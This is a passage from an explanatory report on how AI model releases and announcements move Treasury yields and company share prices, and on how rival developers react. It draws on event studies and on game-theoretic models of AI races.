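An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, from September 2025, covered 15 events from 2023 and 2024. It included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which they have since moved to a supplementary test, and compared median yields instead of running a regression. Over the 30-day window, the p-value was 0.038 for thirty-year Treasuries but 0.150 for ten-year ones, so the finding depended on the longest bonds. The new version has twice as many events and stronger results at medium maturities, and it adds the comparison of good and bad news.

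Some of the earlier findings have weakened. In the 2025 version, the dollar fell significantly around releases, but the current version shows no clear pattern. The implied change in beliefs per release is also roughly half as large.

The 2025 version also found that yields moved no more than usual around releases. Only their tendency to fall was unusual. Important news should cause larger moves, in either direction, so this result suggests that AI news had a modest influence on bonds during those weeks, though it doesn't refute the finding.

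### How large a change in beliefs?

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple version of the interest-rate relation to infer investors' beliefs from the fall in yields. They assumed that AI begins to affect long-run growth after ten years, and looked at the real yield investors could lock in for lending from then on. Compared with other dates, that yield fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release.

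If lower expected growth explains the whole fall in yields, γg must have fallen by 0.098 points, which with γ = 2 means expected growth fell by 0.049 points a year. If extreme outcomes explain all of it, the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance (δ) must have fallen by 0.098 points, because δ has no multiplier. A mixture of the two would also fit. More uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but its effect would compound over time and tilt the yield curve, and the researchers found almost no tilt.

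Another of their checks is evidence that extreme outcomes are not the whole explanation. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless to their owners if humanity went extinct, so a change in only the chance of extinction should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change at maturities of nine years or more, which suggests that investors were also lowering their long-run inflation forecasts.

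The totals are hard to believe. Thirty releases at 0.049 points each would take 1.47 points off expected annual growth, more than the 1% that Chow and colleagues used as a normal rate. On the other reading, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, so it must have started at least that high, or about 26% over a decade. It would also mean that investors found the models of 2022 to 2025 reassuring. News between releases could have pushed beliefs back the other way, so the totals may not reflect what investors believed by the end. Still, Andrews and Farboodi regard the figures as surprisingly large and their own model as unrealistic, and they take other explanations seriously.

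### Other reasons for yields to fall

If investors expect AI to raise growth but send most of the gains to shareholders, safe interest rates could fall even as the economy booms. People who hold safe bonds may own few shares and may worry about their wages. If they expect to be poorer, they will save more, which will lower bond yields. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model of this kind. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

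The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that each household's share of automated labor will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. In that model, expecting such AI raises interest rates substantially.

The economist Ricardo Caballero offers a more optimistic explanation, in which AI makes wealthy people wealthier, they save much of what they gain, and some of those savings go into safe assets such as Treasuries. This explanation doesn't require bond buyers to expect to become poorer. Economists can't distinguish it from Maresca's 2026 explanation using yields alone. They would also need to know who buys bonds after AI news and what those buyers expect to earn.

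Good AI news might also make the government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from Congressional Budget Office estimates of the effect of productivity growth being 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade. The government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth does the reverse, raising tax receipts by more than spending and making the debt easier to repay. By their calculation, an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by about 70 basis points. Across 17 model releases, they found that the ten-year yield fell nine basis points over fifteen days. On their figures, about 0.013 points of extra growth would be enough to produce that fall, which is far easier to believe than the totals above. One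 weakness of the argument is that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

This explanation is easier to test. If Treasuries had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should probably have widened on good news, since corporate debt would not have become safer to the same degree, but it widened around the bad-news releases instead. Andrews and Farboodi are cautious about this second test because AI news also changes how risky some corporate borrowers look.

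The fall in yields may mean that investors expect less growth, more growth that benefits fewer people, or a government better able to pay its debts. If AI releases caused the fall, investors appear to think AI matters beyond the technology industry, but the direction of yields doesn't show whether they are optimistic.

### Open and closed models

Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the study with 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed.

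Yields on thirty-year Treasuries had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points fifteen trading days after closed releases and risen by 11 to 15 after open ones. The effect across all releases combined was close to zero. Open releases may therefore have offset much of the effect of closed releases, which changes how the implausible totals look. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but only a little more than half as far, so part of the difference comes from expected inflation.

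The fall after closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up in most of his tests. The rise after open releases is less certain, because in some tests he couldn't reliably distinguish it from the general trend in yields.

Open models tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, but neither fact explained the difference. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, which is in tension with Andrews and Farboodi's later result. Björkegren's sample mixes two groups that move in opposite directions, which could hide such a pattern, and his estimates within each group were too imprecise to show whether it did. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their sample as a check, yields still fell around good news, but with less statistical significance.

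Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more companies to borrow to invest in AI, which would push interest rates up. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to spread more widely. If so, a bond trader responding to a new model would care about who could use it as well as what it could do.

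## Share prices: who is expected to gain and lose

Share prices give more direct evidence than bond yields about who will benefit from a new AI model, because a share is a claim on one company's future profits. If news helps chipmakers at the expense of software companies, chipmakers' shares should rise and software companies' shares should fall, even if the overall market hardly moves.

### Abnormal returns

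A company's shares can fall on the day of an AI announcement simply because the whole market fell. Event studies therefore use the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return that the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is its sensitivity to the market. If β is 2, the share usually moves 2% when the market moves 1%. Researchers estimate both from prices before the event, often over about 100 trading days. They can then add up the abnormal returns over several days.

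On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 16.9%, erasing $589 billion of the company's market value, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. Suppose α is zero and β is 2, a round number chosen for illustration. The predicted return is then 2 × −1.5% = −3.0%, and the abnormal return is −16.9% − (−3.0%) = −13.9%. Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion, so roughly $485 billion of the loss was abnormal.

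Even that is probably an underestimate, because Nvidia made up between 6% and 7% of the index and its own fall accounted for most of the index's decline. The rest of the market fell by only about 0.4%, and relative to that, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −16%. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes a related problem. Bad news for the chipmaker Intel may raise the shares of its competitor AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises, which makes Intel's performance look worse than it was. AI news often moves several very large companies at once, so estimates of abnormal returns depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

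A common objection is that one-day share price moves are noise, or overreactions that investors soon correct. Later prices help show whether investors overreacted, because an overreaction should reverse.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but Nvidia's shares didn't plunge until a week later. The model hadn't changed in that time, but many more people had heard of it. The day before the plunge, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

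R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's leading model at a fraction of the training cost, so investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. Shares fell more than 19% at the chip designer Broadcom and 15% at the manufacturer TSMC (Fortune, 2025). Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which rely on Nvidia's chips for their data-center businesses, each lost at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW. Even Constellation Energy, which planned to restart a nuclear plant to power Microsoft's data centers, lost more than 20% over a few days (PC Gamer's *Nvidia share price plummets as it loses more than $600B in valuation*). Meta and Apple rose slightly.

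Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day but didn't regain their earlier price until June, after President Trump's tariffs had pushed the whole market down in April. In October Nvidia became the first company to reach a value of $5 trillion, which it held briefly and which was over 40% more than before the DeepSeek fall. Investors seem to have overestimated the threat to chip sales, although they also learned a lot about demand for AI in the meantime.

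Companies that use AI also gained, though less conspicuously. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured how often American companies had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, leaving out AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Between R1's release and 28 January, companies that had mentioned generative AI at all earned abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than those that had not. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money or had trade secrets to protect, which makes sense because R1 was cheap and companies could run it on their own computers. The developers and hardware suppliers averaged abnormal returns of −4.6%.

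The gains for AI users did not reverse over the following month. Zhao also repeated the test using mentions of tariffs instead of AI, and again using the days just before the release, and found no significant effect either time. Zhao's results are better evidence than Nvidia's fall that investors were responding to R1 itself, because they cover hundreds of companies.

### Software companies, early 2026

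On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that can read and edit a user's files. The plug-ins automate work in areas such as law, sales and data analysis. CNN (2026) reported that the following Tuesday, shares in LegalZoom fell 19.7% and those in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 15.8%, their largest one-day drop on record. RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, fell 14%. A fund that tracks the software industry fell 5.7%, and Blue Owl, an investment firm with money in software companies, fell 9.8%.

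Investors feared that businesses would use AI to build their own tools and cancel their subscriptions. But the plug-ins explain only part of the decline. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) described a selloff that was already under way, and only some of its sources named Anthropic as the main cause. The S&P index of software and services companies fell for six consecutive days, losing $830 billion, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

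Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom recovered just over 1% on the Wednesday, while the software fund fell another 1%. On 24 February, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from companies such as Salesforce, Intuit and FactSet. Software shares jumped but did not recover their earlier losses. A fall that lasts three weeks is hard to dismiss as noise. The rebound suggests investors cared whether Anthropic would compete with software companies or work with them.

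Another scare that month concerned AI tools for rewriting old code, including programs in COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compared 24 companies with a benchmark of seven software and infrastructure firms. Over the three trading days centered on 24 February, eight companies that sell services for old systems, such as IBM and Accenture, had an average abnormal return of −6.4%. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies averaged −2.6%, although cheaper modernization should save them money.

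Those results depend almost entirely on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story. If the window starts a day later, the figures shrink to −0.9% and +0.3%. The study presents its results as exploratory, which seems right.

### Cybersecurity companies and Mythos, spring 2026

News about Mythos moved cybersecurity shares in both directions. On 27 March, Fortune reported that a data leak had revealed the model's existence. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell about 5%, and Okta and Zscaler about 6% (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). Tenable was down more than 8% at one point that day (ShareCompare, 2026). Investors worried that AI would replace established security products.

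On 7 April, Anthropic formally announced Mythos and offered it to selected companies for defensive work. CrowdStrike rose 6.2% and Palo Alto nearly 5%, according to Parameter. Two days later CrowdStrike fell 7%, but by 21 May cybersecurity shares were having their best rally on record (Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026)). The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning* reported that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto both reached record highs in August.

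The most likely reason for the reversal is that a model good at finding security flaws makes customers want more protection. Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* describes rising demand after Mythos and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Investors couldn't have known in March about the break-in, which happened in July, but on the day of the first fall, analysts at the investment bank Stephens had suggested that models like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security. Of the four episodes, this one gives the strongest evidence that investors overreacted, since they apparently got even the direction of the effect wrong.

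### The call to slow down, September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models, and Altman soon backed him. Chipmakers' shares fell when markets opened on Monday. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, reports that by the close Nvidia had lost 3.4%, Broadcom 4.8% and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, 7.3%. The French supplier Soitec lost 12.6%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell only 0.6%.

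Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slows, these companies can stop adding data centers and collect the returns on the ones they have. Chipmakers would then lose the spending on new data centers. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and others time to catch up. Meta's shares would rise under either explanation, so we can't tell from that morning's prices which is correct.

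Other news could also have moved share prices. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the ten-year Treasury yield had touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. These worries might explain a general fall in technology shares, but they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while some of their biggest customers rose. But Amazon, another large customer, fell 1.6%.

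Nvidia's move was not especially large. Its abnormal return was about −2.2%, assuming a β of 2 and using the Nasdaq as the benchmark. Less than three weeks earlier, its shares had risen 8.7% in a day after it forecast revenue growth of about 70%. They had also fallen about 5% over the four trading days before Amodei's statement affected the market, so Monday's loss continued an existing decline.

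It is hard to tell how long the effect of his call lasted, because AI shares sold off again in early November for a different reason, the prospect of tighter rules for data centers. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since the developers had not announced a halt to training. If other investors came to agree with him, chip shares could have recovered even if no one had changed their mind about how a real slowdown would affect them.

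### Do announcements mostly move value between companies?

In the DeepSeek figures, gains fall well short of losses, whereas the two would roughly cancel out if AI news only moved value from some companies to others. Zhao estimates that R1 added about $200 billion to the value of the 733 companies that had mentioned generative AI, about a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day. The two figures cover different periods, and Zhao's is relative to companies that had not mentioned generative AI, but the gap is large. Some of the benefit may have gone to private companies and to consumers, whose gains don't appear in share prices.

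Expected spending on chips explains why chip shares fell in January 2025 and September 2026, when investors had reason to expect less of it. It explains less about the shares of companies that buy the chips. Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the morning of 14 September 2026, but on the afternoon of the DeepSeek fall in January 2025 they were down 2.6% and 3.8%, BusinessDay reported. DeepSeek's R1 model could reduce their costs, but it also competed with the AI they sold.

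In the software and cybersecurity episodes, investors were trying to judge whether AI would replace a company's product or increase demand for it, and the Mythos episode shows how easily that judgment can change. Chip spending doesn't explain these episodes.

A broader study supports the idea that AI progress separates winners from losers. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. They then estimated each company's "AI beta", or how strongly its share price moves with that growth. In the five days around releases by frontier developers, shares in companies with high AI betas outperformed those in companies with low ones by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap shrank to 0.9% and was significant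 only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had less effect.

Shares in the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas outperformed those in the lowest fifth by an average of 0.60% a week. Borri and his colleagues still found an average weekly gap of 0.34% when they excluded weeks with frontier releases, which were a minority. Investors therefore seem to revise their views gradually as well as on announcement days.

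Chipmakers account for only part of this result. Controlling for semiconductor shares when estimating the betas reduced the weekly gap from 0.60% to 0.35%, while controlling for technology shares in general reduced it only to 0.49%. Exposure was most positive in retail. Since the study compares two groups of companies, it can't show whether AI raised or lowered the value of the whole market.

Chou, Chen and He found in *OpenAI's technological announcements* that Taiwanese shares associated with AI beat those of similar companies around OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap widened over longer windows, which is further evidence against a quick reversal. Björkegren's study of 47 open and closed models, which found opposite movements in bond yields, also found hints that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than closed ones, as they did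 after R1. The results were too noisy for him to be confident.

### Pressure on developers

Share prices also affect what developers can afford to do. A higher price lets a listed company raise the same money by selling fewer shares. To raise $10 billion, for example, it would need to sell about 120 million shares at $83 each but only 101 million at $98.85. AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares, so a falling price cuts their pay and may help rivals recruit them. Private companies are affected too, because the share prices of listed companies influence what investors will pay for a stake in a private one.

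Anthropic became much easier to study when it listed its shares in November 2026. It priced them at $83, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). They opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and by the end of the day the company was worth $1.75 trillion. Anthropic now faces pressure from shareholders to profit from a technology that its own leaders call an existential threat (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Amodei described the conflict between safety and progress as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

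The following week, the shares dipped below $83. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

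A few hours of trading can't show that shareholders welcomed the delay, although the price should have fallen if they mainly wanted faster releases. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate a β and calculate a reliable abnormal return. Shareholders may also have been relieved that the measures were mild, since Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

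Reuters took the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports that Amodei promised on the first day of trading that business and political pressure would not set the pace of development. Neither is strong evidence, because Reuters was inferring a motive and Amodei would have had good reason to make that promise whether or not he could keep it. A shorter wait might also reflect fear of falling behind rivals, which can influence even a company with no shareholders.

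Investors can also move money to a developer that doesn't slow down. The Chinese company Z.AI raised $5 billion on the September weekend when American executives called for restraint. The deal shows that money was available to a competitor, though Z.AI must have arranged it beforehand, so it wasn't a response to the executives' call.

Market pressure is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect, and it may not always favor faster development. Alphabet is both a frontier developer and one of the largest buyers of AI infrastructure. If Luria was right about why its shares rose on 14 September, its shareholders expected to profit from a slowdown.

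## How rival developers respond

Shareholders can sell within minutes of an announcement, but a rival developer usually needs a product or result of its own before it can respond. Its response depends partly on what it learned from the announcement.

### What a rival learns

The simplest thing a rival learns from a claimed milestone is that it can be achieved. This helps even without any details, because the rival no longer risks spending months on something impossible. By the start of September 2026, OpenAI had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), the company began work on 1 September, tried several of the problems with a new internal model, and reached its Navier–Stokes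 result in 88 hours. It ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages.

The rumours may have started with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had been working privately on fluid equations for about a year. They got key results on related equations on 15 August and had a computer-checked proof a week later. Buckmaster contacted OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing that news of their progress had reached the company. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. If OpenAI's account is complete, a rumour with no mathematics in it was enough to start the project, but any leaked details would also have given the company a hint about the method.

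Partial disclosure can be enough to show rivals which approach to pursue. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning but said that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach the model to think for longer. It also showed that results improved with more thinking time. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 a little over four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek had to work out most of the method itself, but it knew which general approach had worked.

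Rivals can learn more from a released model than from an announcement, because they can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Rivals could not distill Anthropic's Mythos model while the company withheld it from the public.

Announcements put pressure on managers at rival companies. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The error was trivial, but investors were already worried that Google was losing to OpenAI.

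A rival can also learn how far behind it is, which might make it hurry or give up. Economists and AI researchers have built models of both responses.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

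In a model of an AI race, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". With e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large value of another parameter, µ, means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a one-in-two chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = ½, so each team chooses s = µ/(2e), or complete safety if that is more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

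If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), so stronger teams are more careful. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = lead/e. In both cases s again stops at 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the two teams know | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% | 19% |
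| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

Suppose µ = 2, e = 1 and two strong teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.8, wins, and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that the other team would drop every precaution to overtake it. The leader therefore limits its safety level to the size of its lead, 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Making capabilities public reduces the risk when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5, it cuts the leader's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to zero.

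More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With µ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and from 42% to 67% if all capabilities are public. The one exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large, because a bigger field then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

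A credible announcement moves developers towards the bottom row of the table, because everyone learns something about the announcer's capability. That raises the danger in two of the four columns, lowers it in one and leaves it the same in the other. But the model treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that an announcement helps the laggard catch up, as o1 seems to have helped DeepSeek.

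### When a laggard gives up

Economists have studied patent races since at least the early 1980s, and in many of their models a competitor that falls behind stops trying, which is known as the discouragement effect. If only the winner gets a patent, money spent on finishing second is wasted. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed that even a modest lead can make the other competitor quit.

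Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir pointed out in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019) that news of a competitor's progress is also encouraging when nobody is sure the goal is possible. In an invented example of how the two effects combine, a company is considering a $1.5 billion project, and whoever finishes first will earn $10 billion.

| Situation | Chance that it is possible | Chance of finishing first, if possible | Expected earnings |
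|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 25% | 50% | $1.25 billion |
| A rival shows that it is possible | 100% | 20% | $2 billion |
| The same, but the rival is far ahead | 100% | 10% | $1 billion |

A company should stay out at first, then start a project when a rival announces a milestone, unless the rival is too far ahead. The same announcement may therefore lead one developer to start a project and another to end one.

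The assumption that only the winner earns anything fits AI poorly, because several developers have sold similar models for years and a company that is second in coding may be first in something else. Being behind is therefore a weaker reason to quit than the assumption implies.

A laggard that stays in the race might take more risks, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the participant, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants' choices depended partly on their attitudes to risk, but also on fear of falling behind, what the opponent did and how the early rounds had gone. This is decent evidence that people don't simply relax when they are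 losing. It doesn't test the discouragement effect, because both options were ways of racing. Participants also put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people too.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, suggests that a lagging state's willingness to gamble on a risky technology depends on how hostile it is to its rivals. A state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids the technology until it has caught up, but a capable and very hostile one may take the risk.

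### How much a small lead is worth

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of that model but added luck. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

exp(m·k₁) ÷ [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where k is a state's score and m is "decisiveness", which measures how reliably the better score wins. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m = 1, 77% when m = 6 and 99.8% when m = 30.

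When decisiveness (m) is low, cutting corners adds very little to the chance of winning, so both sides stay careful. When it is high, even the smallest advantage is worth some sacrifice of safety. Publicity calms states that are far apart in capability and alarms those that are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the alarming effect outweighs the calming one only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plotted, public information became more dangerous than private information once m passed about 6.

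They also considered a race in which the loser's mistakes can cause a disaster too. This raises the risk further, because each side bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. AI developers are closer to this version than to the original, since the company in second place still trains and releases its model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include a false claim that sped up a rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States thought it was behind and rushed to build long-range missiles, then found out in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate their model, so the examples aren't evidence of how often countries or companies behave this way.

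### Two code reds

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had described its LaMDA system in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because a chatbot that made things up might damage the company's reputation. Three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products.

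Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. According to a presentation that the Times saw in January, the company planned to review new products faster and to "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing them. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

This is close to the trade in the race model, where a developer accepts less safety in exchange for speed. Google already had the technology, so ChatGPT mostly changed the company's willingness to release it. The effect on Google's research is harder to see. Its merged laboratory did not announce the first Gemini models until December 2023, a year after ChatGPT, and Google would presumably have built a successor to LaMDA anyway.

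Three years later, the companies' positions were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a code red of its own. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personalized daily briefing so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3.

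Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped but was not why it came out that week. She had a reason to play down any panic, but her account is plausible because developers can't usually plan, train and test a major model in ten days. The postponed projects are better evidence than the model's release that Gemini 3 changed OpenAI's work. But the delay to advertising was short, since OpenAI announced in mid-January that it would begin testing ads.

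### Responses to DeepSeek

On 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI would release o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in about two weeks. On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares plunged, he responded to R1 by writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The company released o3-mini four days later, on the schedule he had already given, so its timing doesn't show that OpenAI accelerated in response to R1.

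Other companies seemed to hurry. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are on holiday. Microsoft instead began offering R1 to its cloud customers that same day.

American developers copied some of what had made R1 popular. OpenAI offered free users a reasoning model for the first time, o3-mini, and within a week was showing them more of the model's reasoning. Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August, the company released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019.

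Alphabet and Amazon planned to invest more after DeepSeek released R1, although Nvidia's shareholders had feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. In early February 2025, Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, mostly for AI and cloud computing. Both amounts were well above the previous year's. The companies seem to have concluded that cheaper training would let them do more with their chips. R1 may also have tipped OpenAI's decision to release an open-weight model, but that release came more than six months later, which left plenty of time for other reasons to arise.

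### Responses to Mythos

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model adapted for defensive security work. It offered the model to security professionals who had verified their identity, through a restricted-access program it had started in February, before the Mythos announcement. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual defenders, whereas Anthropic chose a small group of organisations.

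On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that it did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in the 16 days since the Mythos announcement, so the company must already have been close to the same capability. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos.

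### Proofs on the same day

The shortest gaps between rival announcements have been in mathematics. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The companies reached the result independently, according to Самойлова's *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026).

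Four weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two formulas, the determinant and the permanent. Both take a square grid of numbers, multiply together one entry from each row and column, and add up the products for every possible choice of entries, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually outgrows any fixed power of the grid's size.

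OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) describes Anthropic's paper as 70 pages long, with 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's paper was 30 pages long but came with 440,000 lines. OpenAI very probably did not see Anthropic's paper and then produce all of this in that time. In its change log, OpenAI dates the result to 6 November, but it gave no evidence for the date. Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript, so the two efforts may not have been completely separate.

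The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, since both proofs compress the calculation and then use diagonalization, a very old method. Anthropic proved a higher minimum number of steps, on the order of exp((log n)^(4/3)) for an n × n grid, against exp((log n)^(5/4)) for OpenAI. OpenAI's paper also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent.

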